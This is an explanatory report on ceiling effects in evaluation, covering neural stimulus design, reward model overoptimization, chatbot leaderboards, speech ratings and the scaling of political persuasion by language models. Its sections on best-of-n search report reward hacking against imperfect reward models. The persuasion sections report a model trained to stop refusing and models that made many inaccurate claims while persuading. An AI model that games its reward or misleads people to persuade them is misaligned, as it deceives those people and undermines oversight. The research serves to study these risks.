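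Natural images may also do better when there are more of them to choose from. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, built models of individual neurons in V1 and V4. They designed images from scratch and picked those with the strongest predicted responses from 200,000 natural-looking ones. When a second model estimated the responses, both kinds consistently ranked in the top percentiles. But these are predicted responses, and percentile ranks have a maximum, so an image that just beats all 200,000 gets the same rank as one that doubles the best response among them.

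### Sentences that drive the language network

The closest experiment in people used sentences. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) scanned five people's brains as they read 1,000 six-word sentences. The scans measured activity in the language network, a set of left-hemisphere regions that people use to understand and produce language. The researchers then trained a model to predict this activity from the internal states of GPT2-XL, an early language model. They used the predicted responses to choose 500 sentences from 1.8 million existing ones, taking the 250 with the highest predictions and the 250 with the lowest.

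In three new participants, the first group of sentences drew 85.7 per cent more activity than ordinary sentences did. In four others, who read the sentences in blocks grouped by kind, the increase was only 12.9 per cent. Both figures compare the chosen sentences with the average ordinary sentence, not the best one. The chosen sentences also came from existing text, so the experiment shows the value of a large search more than the value of design. In a smaller test with two participants, the researchers made new sentences by gradually altering random ones, and activity rose by 57 per cent. Because the participants were different, that figure doesn't show whether altering sentences works better than searching for them.

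Odd sentences like "Turin loves me not, nor will" drew the most activity, and plain ones like "We were sitting on the couch" drew the least. Activity was highest for sentences that were moderately grammatical and plausible. Tuckute and colleagues suggest that a sentence must be enough like normal language to engage the network at all, and that beyond this point activity increases with the effort of processing it.

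More activity in these regions therefore doesn't indicate more pleasure. Sentences that people rated as more positive drew slightly weaker responses. Firing in a monkey's visual cortex isn't enjoyment or belief either, and none of these experiments tested whether a designed stimulus was more pleasant, funnier or more convincing. *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* comes closer to studying feeling, because it describes images designed for the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. But the design procedure worked on models of the amygdala, and a stronger response in the amygdala would not necessarily be pleasant.

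The monkey experiments show that the strongest response a neural site gives to natural images, at least across a few thousand of them, need not be the strongest it can give. We don't yet know whether a designed stimulus could similarly amuse people more than anything they already know. Amusement depends on many brain areas together, and 39 per cent more firing at one site in V4 may make no difference to how much anyone likes a picture.

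### How much a longer search adds

A sender can also improve by making many candidates and keeping the best. If *F(x)* is the chance that one candidate scores *x* or less, the chance that all *n* independent candidates do so is *F(x)ⁿ*. This determines the expected score of the best one, which depends heavily on how quality varies between candidates.

| How quality varies | Best of 100 | Best of 10,000 | Best of 1,000,000 |
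|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded: every score from 0 to 1 equally likely | 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.999999 |
| Bounded: score of the weakest of ten features | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Normal: standard deviations above the average | 2.5 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Heavy-tailed: multiples of the average | 8.9 | 89 | 886 |

In the first case, the best of a hundred candidates is already within 1 per cent of the ceiling. The second case has the same ceiling, but a joke is only as good as the weakest of its ten features, such as timing or wording, and each feature is equally likely to score anything from 0 to 1. The best of a million such jokes scores only 0.76. So even a very large number of attempts can leave quality well below its ceiling.

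When scores follow a normal distribution, the best score has no ceiling, but it rises more slowly as candidates are added. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises it by about 1.3 standard deviations, and going from 10,000 to a million raises it by only 1.0. In the heavy-tailed case, where the chance of a score above *x* falls only as 1/*x*², every hundredfold increase in candidates makes the best score ten times higher.

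These figures describe stimulus quality, and a bounded response function would still limit the reaction. On the saturating curve *s/(1 + s)*, the hundredfold improvement in the heavy-tailed case raises the reaction only from 0.90 to 0.999. Nobody has measured which of these distributions fits jokes or arguments.

Searching by making complete candidates at random is also inefficient. Suppose the writer of the ten-feature jokes can judge each feature separately and tries ten versions of each. That takes only 100 trials, and combining the best versions gives an expected score of 0.75, almost as high as the best of a million complete jokes. The evolutionary search that Ponce and colleagues used has a similar advantage, because each round builds on the partial successes of the last. When they tried it on units in an artificial network, most of the evolved images produced a stronger response than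 any of more than 1.4 million photographs. One unit responded about 1.4 times as strongly to its evolved image as to the best photograph.

But this kind of search needs thousands of reactions. A monkey can look at several images a second, but a person can't judge 7,500 jokes in three hours. AI developers therefore often train a reward model to predict which outputs people will prefer, and use its predictions in place of most human ratings.

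### When the model of the receiver is wrong

A search for the highest predicted rating finds outputs that people like, but also outputs that the reward model overrates, and these errors can matter more as the search gets longer. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid the cost of human ratings, they used one large reward model in place of people and trained other reward models on its labels. When they optimised against one of these other models, its score kept rising, while the large model's score, which they treated as the true one, rose at first and then fell.

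For a search that keeps the best of *n* outputs, they found that the true score *R* followed this curve:

*R = d × (α − β × d)*, where *d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)*

The quantity *d* measures how far the selection has moved from the system's ordinary outputs, and *α* and *β* are constants fitted to the data. With made-up values of 1 for *α* and 0.2 for *β*, the true score is 1.18 for the best of 100 outputs, 1.22 for the best of 10,000 and 1.02 for the best of a million, so extra search eventually makes the chosen output worse. Gao and co-authors also found that larger reward models and more training data reduced this effect.

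Later work found that the fall can be avoided. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained several reward models and favoured outputs that scored well even when the models' scores were combined cautiously. This practically eliminated the fall when they selected the best of many outputs. The experiment again used a large model in place of people.

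How much a search improves true quality depends on how the prediction errors are distributed. Suppose the predicted score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves of equal width. Picking the highest prediction then gives 71 per cent of the improvement a perfect judge would achieve, however long the search. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the quality is not, a long enough search selects almost purely for error, and the true quality falls back towards the average. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a related result for AI training in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The reward models they examined seemed to have light-tailed errors, so falls like the one in 2022 may have another cause, such as errors that are not independent of quality.

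Something similar happened with human receivers when Tuckute and colleagues altered sentences to lower the brain's response. Their model predicted a drop, but the altered sentences did not produce one. The researchers think this was probably because many of the sentences had turned into something like lists of words, which the model had not seen in training. A flat result of this kind comes from the model of the receiver, which could be corrected using fresh reactions to the new stimuli. Ponce and colleagues had such reactions throughout, because they tested every image on a real neuron. Their evolved images could outdo even images heavily optimised against network models of the neurons.

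## When does a flat score show a limit in the judges and not in the system?

A test has a ceiling effect when most of what it measures scores close to the top of its scale. Suppose listeners rate computer voices out of five. Voice A gets a 5 for 96% of its clips and a 4 for the rest, so it averages 4.96. Voice B gets a 5 for every clip, and so does Voice C, which is far better than B. A chart of these scores would be almost flat even if the voices were improving quickly. The flatness would come from the limit of the scale, so it would not be evidence about how strongly listeners could react to a better voice.

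### Marks out of five

Researchers who build speech synthesis, software that reads text aloud, have struggled with this problem for years. In the usual test, described in *TTSDS2* (2025), listeners hear one clip at a time and rate it from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). Researchers then average the ratings into a mean opinion score. The rating guide in *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) reserves the 5 for speech that is "nearly indistinguishable from a real human voice". A voice that people liked better than any human's would also get a 5.

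Synthetic voices have come close to that standard. In 2018 the developers of Google's Tacotron 2 reported a score of 4.53. King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, writes that naturalness improved steadily for many years and may now be good enough to deceive listeners.

Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, tested how much a clip's score depends on the other clips in the test. They started from an earlier test in which 304 people rated 187 systems built over more than a decade. Five of the eleven top-rated "systems" were recordings of human speech. Only 2 of the 55 pairs among these eleven differed significantly, so by this test the best synthetic voices were mostly level with the recordings.

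Then new listeners rated only those eleven systems, and 25 of the 55 pairs differed significantly. Each system received a similar number of ratings in both tests (304 and 384), so extra data can't explain much of the change. The new test had only 24 listeners, but a test of the top 23 systems with 48 listeners also found 25 differences among the same eleven.

People used the scale differently in the two tests. In the first, nobody gave any of the top eleven systems a 1. Listeners who heard only those eleven gave many 1s, and the lowest-rated system's score fell by 1.28 points. Cooper and Yamagishi call this tendency to spread marks over the whole scale, whatever people hear, range-equalizing bias. The effect was only partial, since high marks were still more common than low ones.

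A system's score can also fall when listeners compare it with better systems. Cooper and Yamagishi describe an experiment in which three older systems lost a full point when listeners rated them alongside four modern ones, and a significant difference between two of the older systems disappeared. Tacotron 2 scored 4.53 in 2018, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study. Those studies used different listeners, sentences and training data, so the comparison is loose, but the lower scores don't mean the design got worse. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) warns that a single mean opinion score means nothing in isolation and that researchers cannot compare it with scores in other papers. A chart of the best published score each year could therefore stay at about 4.5 indefinitely while the voices kept improving.

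### Standards that rise with the systems

Judges can become stricter even when the test stays the same. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million votes cast on Chatbot Arena between May 2023 and August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions never changed. On this website, people put a question to two unnamed chatbots, then choose the better answer, call it a tie or mark both as bad.

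For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs that voters saw often in both years, the share rose from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent. But the ranking held steady, and in 2024, when most of the votes came in, the stronger model in a pair kept winning the same share of the votes that picked a winner.

The rise also appeared in repeated votes from the same network address, so the arrival of fussier voters can't fully explain it. Harder questions can't be ruled out as part of the cause, because the records did not include the text of the questions. But the rise also appeared for easy English questions and in each of the seven most common languages.

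Meanwhile the models on the site improved a great deal. Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical model from August 2024 would score about 78 per cent against a typical one from May 2023. Over those fifteen months, the share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site went from 19.4 per cent to 20.6 per cent, so that share alone does not show the improvement.

Adaptation would produce this pattern of steady satisfaction alongside a clear preference for the newer answers. The flat share hides real progress if the chatbots are meant to give correct and useful answers, but if the aim is to satisfy users, they may be no more satisfied than before. To measure progress toward correct and useful answers, evaluators can keep some unchanged models in the test and subtract the drift in their scores. When Chen and colleagues estimated the drift from other models' pairs and removed it, the average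 trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

### Votes between two outputs

A pairwise comparison, in which judges see two outputs and say which is better, has no top mark. The standard way to turn such votes into ratings is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each system a positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength:

*P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)*

The model does much the same job as Thurstone's method, with a slightly different curve in place of the bell curve. Elo ratings, which come from chess, express the same strengths on a logarithmic scale. If A's rating is *D* points above B's, then

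*P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))*

A 400-point lead means A wins ten times as often as B, and an 800-point lead means a hundred times as often. In principle, the lead can grow without limit.

In practice, careless votes limit how large a lead one system can show over another. Suppose 10 per cent of voters click at random. A system that wins a share *p* of the careful votes then wins 0.9 × *p* + 0.05 of all votes. Even if every careful voter prefers it, it wins only 95 per cent of all votes, which gives it a lead of 400 × log₁₀(0.95/0.05), or about 512 Elo points.

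| Real lead in Elo points | Wins among careful voters | Wins among all voters | Measured lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 76.0% | 73.4% | 176 |
| 400 | 90.9% | 86.8% | 327 |
| 800 | 99.0% | 94.1% | 481 |
| 1,200 | 99.9% | 94.9% | 508 |
| No limit | 100% | 95.0% | 512 |

Tripling the real lead from 400 to 1,200 points raises the measured lead by only 181 points. With few votes, it would be hard to tell a measured lead of 481 from one of 508.

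Intermediate opponents largely solve this problem. Suppose two systems are 800 points apart, with three others spaced evenly between them. Each of the four steps is a real lead of 200 points that votes measure as 176, so the measured steps add up to 704. A direct comparison gives 481. With ten such steps, a real lead of 2,000 points would be measured as about 1,760, while a direct comparison can show at most 512. Regularly adding new systems to a leaderboard creates this kind of chain, even if no one plans it.

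The chain fails when one system is far better than all the others, because its measured lead over the runner-up cannot exceed 512 points and there is no system between them to split the gap into smaller steps. The chain can also fail when each system improves on the previous one by too little for judges to notice. Votes between neighbours then split evenly and the measured differences add up to zero, although the same judges might easily tell the first system from the last.

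Differences in taste cause a more awkward failure. For example, three equal groups of voters might rank the systems A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds of the voters then prefer A to B, and two thirds prefer B to C. Each of these majorities implies a gap of 120 Elo points, which would put A 240 points above C. But two thirds of the voters prefer C to A. One rating per system can't describe these preferences, because the Bradley-Terry model assumes that all the voters are judging the same quality.

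### How much judges agree with each other

If judges disagree, nobody can agree with all of them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) faced this problem when testing whether AI models can judge research. Ten AI safety researchers were asked to score 135 research proposals by the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 on a scale of 1 to 5. At first, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched a colleague's only 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

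The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Researchers outside the discussion agreed with 68 per cent of the preferences that participants held with strong confidence afterwards. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree with these choices 77 per cent of the time. The best of the 19 AI models they tested, Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time.

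As with other human labels, a model can score above this rate of agreement. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher independently picks it with probability *q*. Two researchers then agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which is 0.77 when *q* is 0.87. A judge who was always right would match the researchers' choices 87 per cent of the time. Baig and colleagues selected the choices in the test for confidence, and if those choices are more accurate than the second opinions, the figure would be higher still.

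This calculation assumes that a better proposal exists. If researchers just have different tastes, a model does best by predicting the majority's choice, unless it knows whose taste it has to match. The recorded discussions suggest that taste explains only some of the disagreements. About 17 per cent arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, and 23 per cent because the researchers expected different things to work. Another 21 per cent arose because they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently, which is the closest of these causes to a difference in taste.

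A score of 60 per cent is well below all of these bounds, so disagreement among the judges does not explain it. Part of the shortfall comes from the models, which gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues hid that question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs of proposals that shared a question.

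The gap between models and people is less certain than it looks from the two headline numbers. With only 92 pairs of proposals, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Counting only the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals raises the human figure to 83 per cent. The people also had an advantage because they could talk to each other. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its authors accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals.

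In speech synthesis, listeners have disagreed more about which clip is better as the voices have improved. Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards*, randomly split the listeners who had judged each pair of clips into two halves and checked whether both halves preferred the same clip. The halves agreed 81 per cent of the time for older speech with audible flaws, and 53 per cent of the time for clean speech from four commercial systems. Each of the four systems won between 49 and 51 per cent of its votes.

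Another measure in the same work suggests stronger agreement, but it includes only pairs with a clear majority, which inflates the result. By this measure, 76 per cent of listeners agreed with the majority on the clean speech, compared with 89 per cent on the flawed speech. Suppose fifteen people judge each pair by tossing a coin, and a researcher keeps only the pairs that split 11 to 4 or wider. On those pairs, about 76 per cent of the coin-tossers will also agree with the majority.

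Because these listeners chose between two clips, the top of a five-point scale cannot explain the even split. They may have heard no difference that mattered to them, which would be a receiver limit, or they may have heard one and disagreed about which clip was better, which would be an audience limit. Playing the same pair to the same person on another day would help to distinguish the two, because guesses repeat only half the time, while settled preferences nearly always do. Asonitis and colleagues leave the question open and describe their result as a ceiling on what crowd preference can show, not as proof that the clips sound identical.

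### Experts and crowds

Other judges may still see a difference that a crowd has missed. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) describes a case in machine translation where experts and crowd workers ranked the systems substantially differently. Some automatic measures matched the experts' ratings more closely than the crowd's ratings did, so these measures picked up differences that the crowd had missed.

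Crowds can agree with each other fairly well and still miss such differences. For news summaries, the same work cites a correlation close to zero between expert and crowd ratings. On a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the crowd scored 0.49, while the experts scored 0.41 in their first round and 0.71 in their second. Anyone who chose judges by first-round agreement would have chosen the crowd. Part of the crowd's agreement may have come from a halo effect, in which raters who like a summary overall give it similar marks for every quality.

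Researchers have therefore been wary of claims that machine translation has caught up with people. *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026) cites four papers on how to test these claims of "human parity" and a fifth on whether translation evaluation has itself reached human parity.

### Style and length in chatbot rankings

Votes can also rise for reasons largely unrelated to the quality people are supposed to be judging. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed 137,113 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, a French website similar to Chatbot Arena. After controlling for which model wrote the answer, one standard deviation more bold text went with 19 per cent higher odds of winning, or about 30 Elo points. Adjusting for formatting significantly changed the ratings of 87 models, but the overall order hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.985 between the ratings before and after.

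Length matters more in some rankings. In *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer answer won 72 per cent of the 999 votes that picked a winner, the win rate expected from a 164-point Elo lead. Adjusting for style reduced the gap between the best and worst models from 365 points to 208. But a longer answer may win because it explains more, and the adjustment removes that advantage along with any gained from padding, so the 157-point reduction is not necessarily all due to padding.

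*SocialArena* (2026), which tests role-playing, found almost no preference for length, with the longer answer winning 51 per cent of the time. The judges had detailed criteria and had to justify every choice, which may have reduced any bias towards longer answers. But in half of the pairs, the winning and losing answers differed by only about three tokens (a token is a short word or part of one), so the judges had little extra length to reward.

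These effects make a rising score as hard to interpret as a flat one. Suppose chatbots' answers had become as useful as voters can recognise. Developers could still raise their leaderboard scores with bold text and longer answers, and the rising scores would hide the receiver limit.

### Telling the limits apart

The easiest way to check a flat score is to make the items harder. The findings of a 2025 machine translation competition, cited in *Contrastive ESA* (2026), are subtitled *Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets*. In speech synthesis, *Iterate to Differentiate* (2026) found that automatic scores for strong systems fell within about 2 per cent of each other, and it proposes repeated synthesis to separate them. If two joke writers tie on jokes about cats, we could ask both for jokes about invoices. A clear winner would show that one writer is more capable and that the first topic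 was too easy. It would not show that anyone can write a funnier joke about cats, so a receiver limit on that topic could still be real.

Expert judges can settle whether a flat score shows a limit in the public or in the system if the public's reaction is only a proxy for quality, as in translation. But they can't overrule an audience when the goal is the audience's reaction. A comedian may admire the construction of a joke that gets no more laughs than a simpler one, even though this audience has stopped responding to the improvement.

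Researchers can also measure behaviour, such as how long listeners stay with an audiobook or how much money people give after reading an appeal. An attitude scale in a persuasion study ends at "strongly agree", while a donation can increase until the donor's money runs out. Behavioural measures also have limits. Counting the words that listeners mishear would no longer separate the best voices, since even an automatic transcriber made no errors on 72 per cent of the clean clips that Asonitis and colleagues studied. Listening time cannot exceed the hours people have free, which is an access limit.

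Elo ratings have no maximum, unlike scores on a fixed scale, but they measure how reliably people prefer one thing to another, not how much more they enjoy it. If readers compared two copies of a joke, one with a spelling mistake, perhaps 99 per cent would prefer the clean copy. That would give it a lead of about 800 points, though it is hardly any funnier. Scores on a humour leaderboard could therefore keep rising even if readers found the jokes no funnier than before.

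Letting people choose their own numbers, as Stevens did with loudness, comes closer to measuring the size of their reaction than asking for marks out of five. If those numbers keep rising while marks out of five stay flat, the limit is in the scale. Showing a receiver limit, meaning a limit in the people judging, takes more evidence. Their own numbers and their behavioural responses must stop increasing, and the same person, asked twice to choose between the newer and older outputs, must no longer choose consistently, even though experts can still show that the newer one is better.

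## Does persuasion level off as models grow?

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how persuasion changes with model size by showing people political messages from 24 models. The smallest had 70 million parameters. The largest were GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, which the researchers assumed had 300 billion because their developers have not published the sizes. Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten US issues, such as border restrictions and assisted suicide, for a total of 720 messages.

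In April and May 2024, 25,982 Americans read one message by a model, one by a human, or none. They then rated their agreement with the position on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect of a message is the gap between its readers' average rating and the average of people who read nothing. A model of average size moved its readers by 5.77 points, and the effect rose with size along this curve:

*effect = 5.77 + 1.26 × ln(N/N₀)*

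Here *N* is the number of parameters and *N₀* is the average size. Multiplying the number of parameters by ten adds 1.26 × 2.3, or 2.9 points. The gain is the same from 70 million to 700 million as from 30 billion to 300 billion, although the second step adds over 400 times as many parameters. Models with 7 to 13 billion parameters were about as persuasive as the two largest, and no model was significantly more persuasive than the human messages.

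This relationship is logarithmic, so it has diminishing returns but no ceiling. The researchers also tried curves that could bend further, but these did not fit significantly better. They expected gains to stop soon because of a different finding.

### A perfect score for staying on topic

Hackenburg and colleagues scored each message for "task completion", giving one point each for correct English, being on the right topic and arguing for the right side. Models that averaged 2 or less persuaded nobody, and persuasion rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. Length, readability, emotional language and moral language did not reliably predict persuasion. After the researchers adjusted for task completion, larger models no longer had a significant advantage.

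The two largest models already scored 3 out of 3, so they could not improve on this measure. The published version concludes that making models larger "may not much increase" the persuasiveness of single messages. An earlier version, *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024), predicted an imminent ceiling of about 12 points for models not specially trained to persuade.

A perfect score here is the limit of a scale that measures the messages, not the readers. A competent school essay and a great speech would both score 3. Large models already stay on topic, so they can't become more persuasive by learning to do that, but they might by choosing better arguments. The adjustment also doesn't prove that coherence caused the improvement, because other abilities grow along with coherence and it wasn't randomly assigned.

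The same data suggest that readers could have moved further. Even after allowing for differences between models and between issues, the effects of individual messages had a standard deviation of 3.42 points. If they followed a bell curve, the best of a hundred messages would be 2.5 standard deviations, or 8.6 points, above the average. Some of this spread must come from garbled messages by small models, so the best coherent message would probably beat the average by less than that. But if some messages reliably do better than average, the average effect can't be the limit of how far readers can be moved.

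### Conversations, training and prompts

These models dated from 2024 or earlier and had one short message each. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested longer exchanges in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025). British adults talked by text with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them of one of 707 political positions. The three experiments had 76,977 participants, though some people took part more than once. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

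GPT-4o was much more persuasive in conversation than in a single message. A 200-word message moved people 6.1 points on the 0 to 100 scale, and a conversation moved them 2.9 points more. The effect of a single message was therefore not the limit of how far GPT-4o could move people.

The researchers then compared several ways of making the conversations more persuasive. Leading models started from an effect of about 10 points.

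| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power for training | 1.6 |
| A hundred times the computing power (extrapolated) | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 in place of GPT-4o of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Best of at least 12 replies at each turn, small Llama model | 3.0 |
| Best of at least 12 replies at each turn, leading models | 0.6 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
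| Information about the person | 0.4 |

The gain from computing power was again logarithmic. The message experiment's gain of 2.9 points was for ten times the parameters, which takes a hundred times the computing power if developers increase the training data in proportion to the model. That comes to about 1.5 points per tenfold increase in computing power, almost the same as in the conversations. The two projects' curves are therefore much alike, although their conclusions about scaling seem to conflict.

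Persuasion may level off faster than a logarithmic curve. Within the Llama family, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised the effect from 5.2 points to 8.0, and going to 405 billion raised it only to 8.7. For each tenfold increase in computing power, the effect grew by 2.9 points in the first step and 1.0 in the second. This could be due to chance, since the first two effects have margins of error of about a point. Among models the researchers trained the same way, a flexible curve predicted the results somewhat better than a straight line on a logarithmic axis, but not significantly. The choice between the two matters mostly for forecasts.

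Among models that companies had post-trained with their own methods, computing power hardly predicted persuasion. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with an estimated gain of 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9. GPT-4o of March 2025 moved people 11.8 points, while GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which probably took far more computing power to train, moved them 10.5 and 9.1.

The two versions of GPT-4o differ in their post-training, the further training that a model gets after it has learned from its main body of text. OpenAI has not published what it changed. Hackenburg and colleagues also tried their own method. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion, then had the persuading model write at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and send the one with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of a Llama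 model with 8 billion parameters from 5.9 points to 9.0, a gain of 51 per cent. The Llama model, which is small enough to run on a laptop, was then as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

The same method added only 0.6 points for the leading models. The researchers suggest that these models' candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much. If so, the small gain is due to the lack of variety in the sender's replies and is weak evidence about the receivers. The researchers also picked only among replies written under the same prompt, which narrowed the choice further.

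Training a model to copy successful conversations added 0.3 points, which was not significant. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, got a better result from a similar method. They trained a Llama model of the same size first on conspiracy websites, to stop it refusing requests, and then on persuasive arguments. In an experiment with 835 Americans, the second step raised attitude change from 0.103 to 0.178 on their scale. A third step, which taught the model to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments, raised it to 0.185, which was not a significant improvement.

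That plateau is weak evidence of a limit on how far readers can be persuaded. The third step reused the arguments from the second, so the model may have had little left to learn from them. The experiment also found, puzzlingly, that GPT-4's personalised arguments moved people no more than neutral texts did (0.055 against 0.056), whereas GPT-4-Turbo was among the most persuasive models in the much larger message experiment.

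### Facts, errors and personal details

Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight prompts, including ones that told the model to use stories or appeal to the person's moral values. Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best, shifting people's views by 10.6 points, 27 per cent more than the 8.3 points from a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling did no better than the plain instruction, and asking the model to draw out the person's views before arguing did worse.

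Across the prompts, each extra factual claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. But each extra claim may add less as the number of claims grows. In an earlier set of conversations with GPT-4o, the request for facts added 6.4 claims and 2.7 points, or 0.41 points per claim. In the last experiment, which used stronger models, it added 17.5 claims and 2.8 points, or 0.16 points per claim. The prompts and models differ in other ways too, but we would expect this drop if people can take in only so many facts in nine minutes.

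More claims also meant more errors. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other prompts. The newer version of GPT-4o was also more persuasive than the older one, but its accuracy was about 13 percentage points lower. The evidence suggests that an honest persuader would not level off sooner, or not by much. When a large Llama model was told to make facts up, its claims became slightly less accurate but it was no more persuasive, so the errors seem to be a by-product of making many claims.

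Personal details helped surprisingly little. The researchers gave some models the person's starting opinion and reasons, and in some versions also facts such as age, education and party. This added 0.4 points on average, and no version added more than 1. Two earlier experiments found no clear benefit. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested messages that GPT-4 tailored to each reader. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tested both tailored and interactive messages.

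If the audience were limiting persuasion, tailoring arguments to each person should help a lot. It doesn't, so either most people respond to much the same arguments, or the models fail to make good use of the information they are given. The conversations can't fully distinguish these explanations, because even a model without a profile of the person could adapt to what they typed.

### Do newer models persuade better?

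*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found older models about as persuasive as people. It combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7. The average difference between AI and human persuaders was 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. However, results differed between studies far more than chance would explain. If AI and human persuaders had both reached a limit on how far people can be moved, the individual studies should also have found ties. Models have since done better, as the title of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) indicates.

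*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments, run in August and November 2025, that tested seven leading models on 19,145 American participants. The issues were a federal minimum wage of $15 an hour and lower college fees for illegal immigrants. The experiments measured the percentage of participants who ended up on the side the model argued for, so their results in percentage points are not comparable with points on a 0 to 100 attitude scale.

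In the first experiment, conversations with AI raised support for the lower fees by 20.3 percentage points, and a campaign video raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the conversations moved opinion by 13.6 points. The researchers had no working video for that issue, so they adjusted a result from an earlier experiment to estimate a video's effect at 5.9 points. The models beat a common campaign method, but this doesn't show that they argue better than people, because the videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while a typical conversation ran to seven turns and over 600 words from the model.

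Chen, Kalla and Le conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive. Their minimum wage results allow a rough check of this, because three of the four developers had released a newer model by the second experiment.

| Developer | August 2025 | Effect | November 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.9 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.7 |
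| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.1 | Gemini 3 | 13.6 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 11.7 | GPT-5 | 14.5 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 12.7 | Grok 4 | 10.7 |

The three developers' average rose from 13.9 to 14.9. The experiments differed slightly, though. In August everyone heard arguments against the higher wage, while in November the model argued against whatever the person already believed. Grok 4 was in both experiments and its score fell by 2 points, which gives some idea of how much the design matters. Relative to Grok 4, the newer models gained about 3 points, with a margin of error of up to 4 points either way. The results are therefore consistent with either a useful improvement or no improvement.

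The British conversations show that progress can be uneven. In one experiment, GPT-3.5 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o both moved people about 8.5 points, although GPT-4o took roughly 15 times as much computing power to train. GPT-4.5 moved people 11.4 points in the same experiment, so someone who had tested only the first two models might have mistaken 8.5 points for a ceiling.

Persuasiveness differed more between developers than between generations of models. Across both issues in November, Claude Sonnet 4.5 persuaded 18.7 per cent of people and Grok 4 persuaded 11.8 per cent. The two models talked to similar people about the same questions, so more of the people who talked to Grok 4 could probably have been persuaded.

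The instruction to use facts did not help overall this time. GPT-5 scored 20.4 per cent with the plain instruction, the highest of any combination of model and instruction, but 11.0 when told to use facts, which was close to the lowest. GPT-4.1 had also scored lower with the facts instruction in August. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 17.4 to 20.3 and Grok 4 from 10.4 to 13.7, but these gains are small relative to the uncertainty. An experiment therefore measures a model together with its instructions, and a poor result may only mean that nobody has found the right instructions.

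### How much room is left?

Persuasion measured on a scale that ends at 100 has to level off eventually. The average room left for persuasion is 100 minus the average rating, however opinions are spread. In the last of the British experiments, people averaged 71.5 after a conversation. The conversations had raised their ratings by about 10.5 points, so without one they would have averaged about 61, leaving about 39 points of room.

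| | Average rating | Points gained | Share of the room used |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conversation | 61 | 0 | 0% |
| Average conversation | 71.5 | 10.5 | 27% |
| Instruction to use facts | 74.5 | 13.5 | 35% |

To find out how persuasive the methods could be together, Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations with the most promising combination of model, training, prompt and personal details. These conversations moved people 15.9 points, about 40 per cent of the room left on the scale. Among people who had disagreed at the start, the effect was 26.1 points. They had started below the midpoint, with more than 50 points of room, so the effect used at most slightly more than half of it.

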